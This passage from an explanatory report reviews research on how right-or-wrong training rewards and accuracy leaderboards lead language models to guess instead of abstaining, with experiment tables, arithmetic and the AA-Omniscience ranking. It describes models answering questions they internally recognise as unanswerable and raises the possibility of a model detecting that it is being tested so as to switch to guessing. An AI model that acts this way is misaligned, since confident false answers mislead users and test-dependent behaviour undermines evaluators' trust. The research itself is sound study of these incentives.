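| No scoring rule | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| Told to guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

o4-mini's accuracy is 4.6 points higher than GPT-5-mini's, but its error rate is 56.0 points higher. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses L points, o4-mini scores 20.6 − 76.8L and GPT-5-mini scores 16.0 − 20.8L. The two are equal at L = 4.6/56.0, or about 0.08, and GPT-5-mini leads at any larger penalty. That threshold is about a third of the quarter-point penalty common in multiple-choice exams. GPT-5-mini also has the higher F-score, 23.4% to 20.9%. At L = 1, however, GPT-5-mini scores −4.8 and o4-mini −56.2, so a model that declined every question would beat both with a score of zero.

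The second test is more informative because it compares GPT-5-mini with itself. When the prompt told it to guess, its accuracy rose by 5.8 points and passed o4-mini's by a small but statistically significant margin. It answered about 62 more questions in every 100 than it had before. Assuming its answers to the other questions changed little, it got roughly 6 of those 62 right, or about 9%, compared with 43% on the questions it had answered without being told to guess. GPT-5-mini had therefore been declining mostly questions that it would have got wrong. The older model had led on accuracy because it answered more readily, not because it had greater knowledge.

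In OpenAI's companion post of September 2025, Kalai and colleagues gave slightly different figures: 22% right, 26% wrong and 52% unanswered for GPT-5-mini, and 24%, 75% and 1% for o4-mini. With these figures, the break-even penalty is even lower, at about 0.04. The post's figures come from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, whereas the *Nature* experiment ran the models through OpenRouter, an intermediary service, with default settings and GPT-4.1 as the grader. The paper includes no explanation for the gap, but a difference in settings or grader could easily account for a few points.

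This evidence does not show why GPT-5-mini abstains more than o4-mini. The two models belong to different generations and probably differ in their training data, size and reasoning as well as in how OpenAI rewarded their answers. To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers have to train copies of the same model with different rewards, which they have done with smaller, openly available models.

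### How a right-or-wrong reward treats abstention

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) reports that almost all successful uses of this method for reasoning give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, which is binary scoring applied during training instead of on a leaderboard.

A common version of the method, group relative policy optimisation, judges each sampled answer against the other answers to the same question. If r is the reward for one answer, its advantage is

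(r − mean of the group's rewards)/(standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose a model samples eight responses, of which one is right, five are wrong and two are abstentions.

| Response | Number | Reward (1 or 0) | Distance from mean | Reward (+1, 0 or −1) | Distance from mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
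| Right | 1 | 1 | +0.875 | +1 | +1.5 |
| Wrong | 5 | 0 | −0.125 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Abstention | 2 | 0 | −0.125 | 0 | +0.5 |

Under the right-or-wrong reward, the mean is 0.125. Abstentions and errors both score 0.125 below the mean, so training discourages them equally. Under the three-level reward, the mean is −0.5 and an abstention scores 0.5 above it, so training encourages it. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation rescales them without changing their signs.

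The right-or-wrong reward gives an abstention the same score as an error, but the one lucky answer raises the average for guessing. The six attempts average about 0.04 above the mean for all eight responses, while the abstentions sit 0.125 below it, so training makes the model more likely to attempt an answer and less likely to abstain. If the sixth attempt had also failed, all eight responses would have scored zero and the model would have learned nothing from the question. Under this reward, an abstention can never score above the mean, and it scores below the mean whenever another sample is right.

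The three-level reward raises or lowers abstention depending on the question. With five right answers, one wrong answer and two abstentions, the mean reward would be +0.5, and each abstention would score 0, which is below the mean. An abstention scores above the mean when wrong answers outnumber right ones. This corresponds to the 50% confidence threshold that an error penalty of 1 sets.

### Experiments with the reward

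In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two open models with each kind of reward and tested them on four sets of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. Their version of the right-or-wrong reward scores both errors and abstentions −1 instead of 0, but this doesn't change the result of the advantage formula. The table shows the percentages of questions answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined, averaged over the four tests. The declined percentages are calculated by subtraction.

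| Model and setting | Before training | Right-or-wrong reward | Three-level reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no documents | 22.7 / 61.4 / 15.9 | 28.6 / 70.6 / 0.8 | 18.6 / 12.9 / 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no documents | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with documents | 38.6 / 46.5 / 14.9 | 47.9 / 50.1 / 2.0 | 37.6 / 14.6 / 47.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with documents | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 |

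The right-or-wrong reward nearly eliminated abstention and raised accuracy in all four cases. For Llama with documents it also reduced errors, so the models had become better at finding answers as well as guessing more. Errors rose in the other three cases.

Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, the three-level reward lowered accuracy by 5.7 to 10.3 points and the error rate by 28.9 to 57.7 points. In all four comparisons, the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward would score higher on an accuracy leaderboard but lower with an error penalty of 0.3. o4-mini and GPT-5-mini show the same pattern, but here the researchers know that the change in reward caused it.

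Under the formula in *TruthRL*, training discourages abstention only in groups where right answers outnumber wrong ones. The paper's explanation oversimplifies this by including any group that contains both an abstention and a right answer. In the group of eight above, which contains one right answer, an abstention still has a positive advantage.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found a similar result when they trained four open models on competition mathematics problems with a right-or-wrong reward. They then tested the models on unanswerable questions, including word problems with missing information and questions such as where all aliens are located. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models declined 1% or less after training. The prompts told the models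 to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know, but that reply was never rewarded on the ordinary training problems.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at Meta, covers a much wider range of questions. It combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, some with false premises, some with missing details and some with no settled answer. It also compares two reasoning models, s1.1 and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average. This much-quoted figure is weaker evidence about rewards than it looks, because both models learned to reason by imitating the written reasoning of other models, not through a right-or-wrong reward of their own.

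A more direct test in the same study uses Tülu 3, a family of models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, released a copy after each stage of post-training. On most kinds of question, abstention improved as the model learned from example answers and then from comparisons between answers, but declined after the final stage, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards on mathematics and instruction-following. The exception was questions with missing context, where abstention dropped sharply during the first stage, before reinforcement learning began. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the example answers included too few questions of that kind. The measurement is fairly noisy, since the language model that identified abstentions was right in 88% of the cases the team checked by hand.

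Reasoning models often seem to recognise that a question is unanswerable but answer it anyway. In *AbstentionBench*, their written reasoning expressed doubt more often than their final answers did. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that such models have some internal grasp of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. One would expect this gap from a reward that depends only on the final answer. The gap also suggests that the ability to recognise an unanswerable question survives training. A system prompt that listed situations in which to abstain raised abstention in both reasoning and ordinary models. Similarly, a single instruction switched GPT-5-mini from declining most questions to answering nearly all of them.

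These studies use unanswerable questions, whereas SimpleQA's questions all have answers. A model might be good at spotting a missing number in a word problem but bad at recognising that it cannot recall a date, or the reverse. Of the experiments so far, only *TruthRL* mainly tests whether a model recognises gaps in its own knowledge.

Evidence from commercial models is mixed. Shi and colleagues and Damani and colleagues both cite OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini as evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more than models without reasoning training. But in the original SimpleQA results, OpenAI's first reasoning models abstained more than their non-reasoning counterparts. o1-mini declined 28.5% of the questions, compared with 0.9% for GPT-4o-mini, and o1-preview declined 9.2%, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. OpenAI also reported in its September 2025 post that GPT-5 hallucinated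 significantly less than earlier models, especially when reasoning. If right-or-wrong rewards made all these models more likely to guess, other parts of their training sometimes outweighed that effect.

### What it costs to reward abstention

Shi and colleagues made the smallest change, replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions on which only "I don't know" earned the point. Three of the four models then declined to answer 79% to 85% of the unanswerable word problems, but the fourth, which has 1.5 billion parameters, declined only 4%. Each model's average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 2.0 to 3.6 points, with the 1.5-billion-parameter model losing 2.2.

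The reward partly explains the loss of accuracy. Abstaining on a solvable problem still earns nothing, so a model should abstain only if the problem is more likely to be unanswerable than the model is to get it right. If 10% of problems are unanswerable and the model can't tell which, it should abstain whenever its chance of answering correctly is below 10%. If half are unanswerable, it should abstain whenever it can't tell whether a problem is solvable. At that proportion, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from about 55% to 45%.

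Faulty training data may have added to the loss. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the unanswerable versions, and about 13% of those the researchers checked were invalid, so training probably rewarded some refusals of solvable problems. The experiment may also understate the loss outside mathematics. After training, two of the models declined 94% and 99% of the unanswerable factual questions, but the only answerable questions Shi and colleagues tested them on were mathematical, so the models may have started to decline factual questions they could have answered.

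*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied the reward for abstaining on medical exam questions with four options plus "I don't know". The reward was 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a fixed amount r for abstaining. An answer with probability p of being right has an average reward of 2p − 1, so answering has a higher average reward than abstaining when p > (1 + r)/2. The results are the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

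| Reward r | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

At r = −0.5 the threshold equals the chance of guessing correctly among four options, so abstaining never scores better than guessing, and neither model abstained. Raising r to 0.3 lowered Qwen's accuracy by 12.6 points and its error rate by 29.0 points. Granite, the smaller model, abstained on every question. The reward didn't justify this, because at r = 0 Granite had been right on 71% of the questions it attempted, which is above the 65% threshold for r = 0.3. With only about 100 test questions, each percentage could easily be off by several points, but Granite's fall from 49% to zero is too large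 to be noise.

The same study found a second obstacle in open-ended mathematics. Before training, Granite said "I don't know" on only 0.03% of the problems. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model already does some of the time, and with eight samples per problem, an abstention would appear about once in 400 problems. With r = −0.25, the trained model got 66.0% right and never abstained. Jha and colleagues then tried teaching the model to abstain on a random 30% of questions before reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning with r = −0.5, this model got 35% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%.

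They compare that result with the untrained model and find that errors fell by 28 points and accuracy by about 10. The comparison with the model that never abstained is much less favorable, with accuracy falling by 31 points and errors by 8. The penalty for an error would have to be almost four times the reward for a right answer to justify that trade. The results also suggest that a developer who has trained abstention out of a model may not get it back just by changing the reward.

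Damani and colleagues leave abstention aside and train for calibration. Their model gives an answer together with a confidence q between 0 and 1, and earns

1 − (q − 1)² if the answer is right, and −q² if it is wrong.

For an answer that is right with probability p, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, so exaggerating confidence lowers the reward. With honest confidence the average reward is p², which rises with p, so the model should also pick the answer most likely to be right. This is the paper's main theorem. It would not hold with a logarithmic penalty, because an honest 50% answer would earn 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would earn 0.

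Damani and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with this calibration reward and with a right-or-wrong reward, on questions whose supporting paragraphs were sometimes missing. The calibration reward gave 62.1% accuracy and an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 3 points, compared with 63.0% and 37 points for the right-or-wrong reward. On six other tests, the calibration reward gave slightly higher accuracy (56.2% against 53.9%) and a smaller gap (21 points against 46). The untrained model's gap on those tests was 40 points, so the right-or-wrong reward made calibration somewhat worse outside the training task, although it improved calibration within the task.

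This remedy lowers accuracy on the training task by less than a point, by far the smallest loss among the remedies, but it solves a different problem because it gives no credit for abstaining. Since p² is never negative, the reward still favours an answer with a 10% chance of being right over one that is certain to be wrong. A product built on such a model would have to use the stated confidence to decide which answers to withhold, and each correct answer it withheld would again lower its accuracy.

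### From training rewards to leaderboards

Developers would have reasons to use right-or-wrong training rewards even if nobody ranked their models. Such rewards are simple, need only a known answer, and made models more accurate in every experiment described here. The loss of abstention may be a side effect of a convenient method and have little to do with competition. Rankings could still affect whether a developer tries to restore abstention. Teaching models to abstain generally lowered accuracy, by amounts ranging from about 2 points in Shi and colleagues' experiment to 31 in Jha and colleagues' mathematics test, and a company that ranks its candidate models by accuracy would see that as a step backwards. (In a later experiment by Kalai and colleagues, a method that leaves training unchanged also lowered accuracy.) However, these losses come from small models that were often wrong. A model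 that gets 95% of a benchmark right has few questions on which to abstain, so its accuracy would fall little.

The experiments also isolate a single stage of training, while a commercial model goes through many, including some that reward responses human raters prefer. If one stage makes a model abstain less, a later stage may reverse the change.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5-mini is the clearest evidence against the strong claim that benchmark competition decides whether developers' models guess. The model scored lower than o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy, but OpenAI released it and publicised the comparison as an improvement. Abstaining lowered GPT-5-mini's score by only about 6 points on one test among dozens, and a new model can make up for that with gains elsewhere. Abstaining as often on a multiple-choice benchmark would have lowered the score more, because even a blind guess among four options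 is right a quarter of the time.

GPT-5-mini's response to the instruction to guess suggests that a developer may not have to choose between a model that abstains and one that scores well on benchmarks. A company that runs a benchmark itself could release a model that usually abstains when it is unsure, then add a line to the benchmark prompts telling it to guess. On a leaderboard where someone else writes the prompt, the model would have to detect that it was being tested in order to switch to guessing.

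## An experiment in which fewer false answers meant lower accuracy

A developer can also reduce false answers without retraining a model by adding a check between the model and the user. Kalai and colleagues tried one in February 2026 on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, using the SimpleQA questions. They wanted to see whether a benchmark's scoring would give a company a reason to adopt the check or leave it out.

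The model answers each question twice, independently, then sees the question with both answers and judges whether they agree. The system returns the first answer if they agree and abstains if they don't. A model that knows a date should give it both times, whereas one that is guessing will probably produce two different dates, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. The method takes three calls to the model instead of one. Kalai and colleagues picked it because it is simple, and note that some other methods are more effective or use less compute.

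The experiment first used a closed rubric. The table gives the results as percentages of all questions. The wrong and declined columns were calculated by subtraction from the published scores and may be off by a point or two.

| Model | Check | Right | Wrong | Declined | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 71 | 28 | 1 | 43 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 61 | 9 | 30 | 52 |
| GPT-5 | No | 49 | 44 | 7 | 5 |
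| GPT-5 | Yes | 42 | 14 | 44 | 28 |
| Grok 4 | No | 49 | 47 | 4 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 36 | 15 | 49 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 37 | 30 | 33 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 34 | 20 | 46 | 14 |

Accuracy fell by 3 to 13 points for all four models, but their net scores all rose. A company that ranked its options by accuracy would therefore reject the check, while one that subtracted a point for each error would adopt it.

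The check can pass on an answer or withhold it but can't correct it, so apart from chance differences between the two samples, accuracy could only fall. The experiment measures how far. Net score rose because the check withheld mostly wrong answers, which was not certain in advance. Of the answers it withheld, about 34% were right for Gemini, 29% for Grok, 23% for Claude and 19% for GPT-5. Of those it passed on, between 63% (Claude) and 87% (Gemini) were right.

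The check would raise a model's score if the benchmark penalized wrong answers enough. For Gemini, the check removed 19 wrong answers and 10 right ones per 100 questions, so the penalty would have to exceed 10/19, or about 0.53 points, per wrong answer. For the other three models, the threshold is between about 0.2 and 0.4 points. A modest penalty would therefore be enough to reverse the incentive.

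The check caught about two thirds of the errors made by Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok, but only a third of Claude's. Claude had already declined a third of the questions on its own, and perhaps it made most of its remaining errors consistently. If a model gives the same wrong date twice, the two answers agree and the check misses the error.

### How the trade-off depends on the questions

Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, found a less favourable trade-off with a different check. The model lists the pieces of information a question requires, rates its confidence in each, and answers only if the average reaches a threshold. Şenol tested eleven models on 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. With a threshold of 0.9, the error rate fell from 13.1% to 8.9%. But the models answered only 87.6% of the questions and got 89.7% of those right, so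 accuracy across all the questions fell from 86.9% to about 78.6%.

The models thus lost about two right answers for every error they avoided, so the check would raise their scores only if the penalty for a wrong answer were more than about 2 points. On SimpleQA, the two-answer check lost about half a right answer or less per error avoided. The difficulty of the questions probably explains much of the difference. Models that get 87% of a test right have few errors to catch, so a check that isn't very precise will withhold mostly right answers. Developers may therefore have more reason to reject such a check on easy benchmarks than on hard ones, and it might be a good reason if the penalty is small.

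The experiment establishes that the incentive exists and roughly how large it is. Kalai and colleagues calculated what the check would do to a score, but neither experiment observed a developer choosing to leave the check out. A company might do so for other reasons, such as the extra calls or users' annoyance at a chatbot that declines half of their hard questions. It could also run benchmarks without the check and ship the product with it. A few lost points on one test don't always stop a company from releasing a model either, as OpenAI's release of GPT-5-mini showed.

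### What stating the penalty adds

Kalai and colleagues then repeated the experiment with an open rubric. They added instructions to each question saying that the model should abstain if its chance of being right was below a threshold, and that abstaining would earn a fraction of a point equal to that threshold. A small trial that deducted points for errors instead of giving credit for abstentions had similar results. The scores below are again points per 100 questions, converted to the scale on which an abstention earns zero.

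| Model | L = 0, alone | L = 0, better of two answers | L = 1, alone | L = 1, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 73 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 51 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 51 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46 | 47 | 14 | 17 |

Kalai and colleagues conclude that with an open rubric the method helps at every penalty, including zero, but the method they used at zero was different. There the rule was never to abstain, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead of checking whether they agreed, which is why accuracy rose by a point or two. If the model had withheld inconsistent answers as before, its accuracy would have fallen under the open rubric too, because an abstention still earned nothing. Picking the better answer might also have raised accuracy under the closed rubric, but Kalai and colleagues didn't test that.

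The comparison still supports the narrower claim that a system with one mode for guessing and one for abstaining loses no accuracy if the rubric specifies which to use.

With a penalty of 1, developers would have had at least as much reason to adopt the check when the penalty was hidden as when it was announced. When Kalai and colleagues announced the penalty to the models, the check's gain fell from 23 points to 12 for GPT-5, from 19 to 4 for Grok and from 7 to 3 for Claude, and stayed at 9 for Gemini. The gain shrank because the models scored higher without the check once they knew the rule. Grok rose from 2 points to 22 without the check, slightly more than it had achieved with the check when the penalty was hidden.

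Stating the rule also changed the order of the models. Claude came second when the penalty was hidden, ahead of GPT-5 and Grok, because it already declined many questions, but it came last when the penalty was stated. Its accuracy had been 12 points below GPT-5's, but the gap shrank to 4 when the stated rule was to guess. Kalai and colleagues warn that they used default settings and didn't control for cost, so none of these orders is a reliable ranking. The changes do illustrate the argument that a hidden scoring rule partly rewards models whose usual tendency to guess or abstain happens to suit it.

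At the higher penalties, L = 3 and L = 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though they had been given the rule. Answering "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. A score below zero at L = 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers, excluding abstentions, were right, although it was supposed to answer only above 75%. The closed-rubric results suggest how much the check could help. If those answers had faced a hidden penalty of 3, Gemini with the check would have scored about 34, GPT-5 about zero, and Grok and Claude below zero.

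A leaderboard that used only a high penalty for wrong answers could therefore reward models for not answering. Kalai and colleagues recommend testing each model at several penalties, which would deal with this problem because a model that never answers scores zero when wrong answers carry no penalty.

Users seldom state a penalty, and none of this shows how a model should act when they don't. Without a stated rule, Gemini declined almost no questions and Grok about 4%. Kalai and colleagues suggest that closed-rubric tests with penalties suited to each question could measure whether a model recognises which errors are serious. Someone would have to set those penalties, deciding, for example, how much worse a wrong drug dose is than a wrong film title.

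### Tests of whether models follow a stated penalty

An open rubric works as intended if a model answers exactly when its chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, because the model's confidence shows in which questions it answers, and it doesn't have to report a number. In their experiment, the four models abstained more as the threshold rose, which is a step towards behavioural calibration. Other researchers have found much weaker responses.

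In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told eleven leading models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. The questions came from GSM8K, GPQA and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Whatever the penalty, the models typically declined fewer than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong. Answering nearly everything is reasonable when the penalty is 1 point and a model is usually right, but when the penalty is 100 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure.

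Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, also asked models how confident they were. Neither the models' stated confidence nor their abstention rate changed much as the penalty rose to 100. The researchers then replaced the models' decisions with a simple rule that gave an answer only if the stated confidence exceeded the threshold. On Humanity's Last Exam, this raised the scores of all ten models in their table. They conclude that models often know how uncertain they are but don't act on it.

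Their figures support the second half of that conclusion better than the first. Even with the rule, all ten models averaged below zero at penalties of 10 and above, so abstaining on every question would still have scored higher. The models' stated confidence was also far too high. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, claimed 91% confidence on average, with a calibration error of 84 points. Much of the improvement probably came from declining more questions at penalties where almost any answer could be expected to lose points.

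Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested Kalai and colleagues' wording on smaller, openly available models. He asked 500 trivia questions with and without a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table shows the percentage of questions declined. The first row averages twelve versions of four small models, saved at different stages of training.

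| Model | No rule | 50% | 75% | 90% | No rule, extra line | 50%, extra line | 75%, extra line | 90%, extra line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 versions (3–8B) | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 19 | 17 | 19 | 42 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6 | 17 | 16 | 14 | 18 | 38 | 40 | 41 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9 | 66 | 67 | 66 | 57 | 79 | 80 | 80 |

The models responded strongly to the extra line but hardly at all to the threshold. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% left abstention almost unchanged or slightly lowered it. At a threshold of 75%, a line that permitted abstention without mentioning the threshold led the twelve versions to decline 55% of the questions, while a request for brevity lowered this to 9%. GPT-5-mini fits this pattern, because it responded strongly to the instruction to guess but was one of the models that barely reacted to penalties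 in Wang and colleagues' tests.

A more charitable reading of the flat abstention rates is that the models thought they had less than a 50% chance on nearly every question, in which case they were right to decline those questions at every threshold. Moon accepts that this could explain the results with the extra line, but it can't explain the results without that line, where abstention fell as the threshold rose and some models declined a question at one threshold but answered it at a higher one.

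Moon then removed the need for models to estimate their own confidence. He showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that it was right, and asked whether to give the answer under the rule. The twelve small versions still barely took the threshold into account. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 did much better here, yet their abstention on real questions rose by only about 3 points between the 50% and 90% thresholds. So at least part of the failure lies in applying the rule, which better confidence estimates alone wouldn't fix.

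A program outside the model can apply the rule instead. Moon asked each model whether its answer was correct, used questions with known answers to convert its response into a probability, and had software compare that probability with the threshold. The system then answered 46% of the questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. But the conversion didn't always work on other questions. When Moon fitted it on one trivia set and applied it to another with more obscure subjects, the system scored lower at the 75% threshold than it would have by always abstaining.

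Some earlier tests agree better with the four-model experiment. Moon reports that Wu and colleagues found that leading models declined more multiple-choice questions as the penalty grew, and Kumaran and colleagues found that large models abstained more as a stated threshold rose. But the response was imprecise, since GPT-4o declined 47% of the questions at a threshold of only 10%. The studies differ in models, questions and wording, and no one has varied these one at a time on the largest models. Together they suggest that some leading models adjust to a stated penalty under some conditions, but usually by too little.

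The experiments with a three-level reward showed that training can teach a model to abstain at one fixed penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, each with a different penalty for wrong answers. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut the error rate from 11.4% to 2.75% and raised the abstention rate from almost zero to 34%. A smaller model trained on logic puzzles with a penalty of 20 learned to decline every question, as Granite did on the medical questions.

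A benchmark with open rubrics requires one model to adjust to whatever penalty the prompt states. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model to do this, it abstained only slightly more at higher stated penalties, and it did worse than the copies trained with fixed penalties. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier attempt by another team, in which the error rate stayed about the same whatever threshold the prompt stated.

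Moon's attempt shows that learned abstention can be superficial. He trained a 7-billion-parameter model to abstain at thresholds of 50% and 90%. It then answered 17% of the questions at a threshold of 30%, where it should have answered the most, and 31% at 50%. A version trained at four thresholds answered more questions at 30% than at 50%, as it should. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words." to the prompt made both versions answer more than 90% of the questions at a threshold of 75%, where they had answered 5% or fewer. A developer competing on an open-rubric benchmark could likewise end up with a model that abstains properly only when the prompt looks like the benchmark.

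### Can a model tell what it doesn't know?

Rewarding abstention helps only if a model can tell when to abstain. In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that it can't. Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that learn which text tends to follow which. Ackermann and Emanuilov argue that such a network has no contact with the things the text describes. A continuation can be improbable because the phrasing is unusual, the name is rare or the fact is missing, and in their view nothing inside the model distinguishes these cases.

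If that is right, "I don't know" is just another piece of text, and rewarding it teaches a model which kinds of question that text tended to follow during training. The model will abstain more often, but on unfamiliar questions it will abstain when it shouldn't and still invent answers when it should abstain. Better benchmarks could then change how often models abstain but would do little to improve which questions they abstain on.

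Some of Moon's results fit this prediction. His trained model was no better at choosing which questions to answer than a policy based on how often other models got them right. Moon concludes that it had learned which questions are generally hard, not which ones it could answer itself. But in a smaller trial with a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, training on the model's own record worked slightly better than training on another model's.

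Ackermann and Emanuilov's evidence is weaker than their argument. They put a program they call a Licensing Oracle between a model and the user, which looked up each claim in a structured database and blocked any that the database didn't support. On questions about American rivers and about philosophers, no false answers got through, as one would expect from a program that holds the correct answers. This result shows that an outside check works where a good database exists, which advocates of better scoring don't dispute, but it can't show that a model has no useful signal of its own. Testing their claim that incentives cannot produce reliable abstention would require changing the incentives during training, as Mohamadi and colleagues did.

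The four-model experiment counts against the strongest version of the objection. The check used no outside source, yet 87% of the Gemini answers it let through were right, compared with about 34% of those it withheld. Coherence and truth are correlated closely enough for the check to be useful, although, as Ackermann and Emanuilov would point out, agreement between two answers is a sign only of coherence.

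*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence from inside the models. The researchers examined ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters just before each produced the first word of its reply, when a model has a score for every possible next word. They took the highest score among words that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest among those that would begin an abstention. They did this for answerable questions and for unanswerable ones, such as questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer.

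In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, this difference is larger for the answerable one about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision whether to answer or abstain to typically about 5% of each network's components. Those that promote answering are concentrated in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision.

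They then trained a small classifier to read these components and decide whether to answer. It chose correctly 81% of the time, about 12 percentage points more often than the models' own scores, and cut the share of answerable questions declined from 32% to 13%. The network therefore contained information that the models weren't fully using. But the classifier was trained on questions that people had labelled as answerable or not, so it had outside help in interpreting that information.

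*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that, in all four models tested, a model's stated confidence helped predict whether it would abstain, even after accounting for a separate measure based on the probabilities the model assigned to its words. Stated confidence was worse than that measure at predicting whether an answer was right. A model may therefore act on its sense of confidence and still abstain on the wrong questions.

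Ackermann and Emanuilov have to explain why these signals exist if a model can't distinguish a gap in its knowledge from an unusual sentence. They could reply that the signals reflect how much the training text contained on a subject, which is a proxy for knowledge. Even so, a model penalized for wrong answers can use a proxy that separates right answers from wrong ones to decide when to abstain. Their argument is strongest for errors that a model makes every time, which still accounted for roughly 9% to 20% of all SimpleQA questions after the check.

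Kalai and colleagues have to explain why four leading models, told the exact penalty for an error, still gave so many wrong answers when it was high. They could attribute this to years of training under rules that reward guessing, and Mohamadi and colleagues' results with small models do suggest that a different reward changes the habit. But no one has published the same experiment on a model of GPT-5's size. It is also unclear whether models have the signal they need to abstain. Nguyen and colleagues studied unanswerable questions rather than gaps in a model's own knowledge, for which the signal may be weaker.

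## A public ranking that subtracts points for wrong answers

The researchers calculated the net scores in the four-model experiment themselves, and no company's reputation depended on them. AA-Omniscience has applied the same rule in a public ranking since 16 November 2025. Its publisher, Artificial Analysis, tests AI models and sells its findings to businesses and AI laboratories. The launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), argues that if wrong answers carry no penalty, models and the laboratories that train them have an incentive to attempt every question. If so, a prominent ranking that subtracts points for wrong answers should give developers a reason to release models that abstain more.

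### Questions, grading and launch results

The original test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) explain in *AA-Omniscience* that an automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from academic and industry sources and discarded ambiguous ones. Each question has a short, exact answer. One asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place (24.8).

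Models answer from memory, without documents or web search. The prompt instructs them to make clear when they don't know the answer, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". It therefore discloses that an error scores worse than an abstention, but not how much worse.

A second model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorts the responses into four groups. For the coal question, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and an admission of uncertainty counts as not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of responses in these groups, the net score is

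100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a).

The score runs from −100 to 100. As with any net score, the confidence threshold for answering is 50%. A partially correct answer scores zero, like an abstention.

At launch, only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. The other 33 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. A ranking by accuracy alone would have put Grok 4 and GPT-5 at the top, with 39% each, but GPT-5 also got about 49% of the questions wrong, for a net score of about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% correctly and about 31% incorrectly.

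These proportions don't predict how often a model errs in ordinary use, because Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer. They tested each one on models from many laboratories to make sure the set was hard enough. The ranking also varied by subject, with Claude 4.1 Opus leading in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science.

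### What the hallucination rate measures

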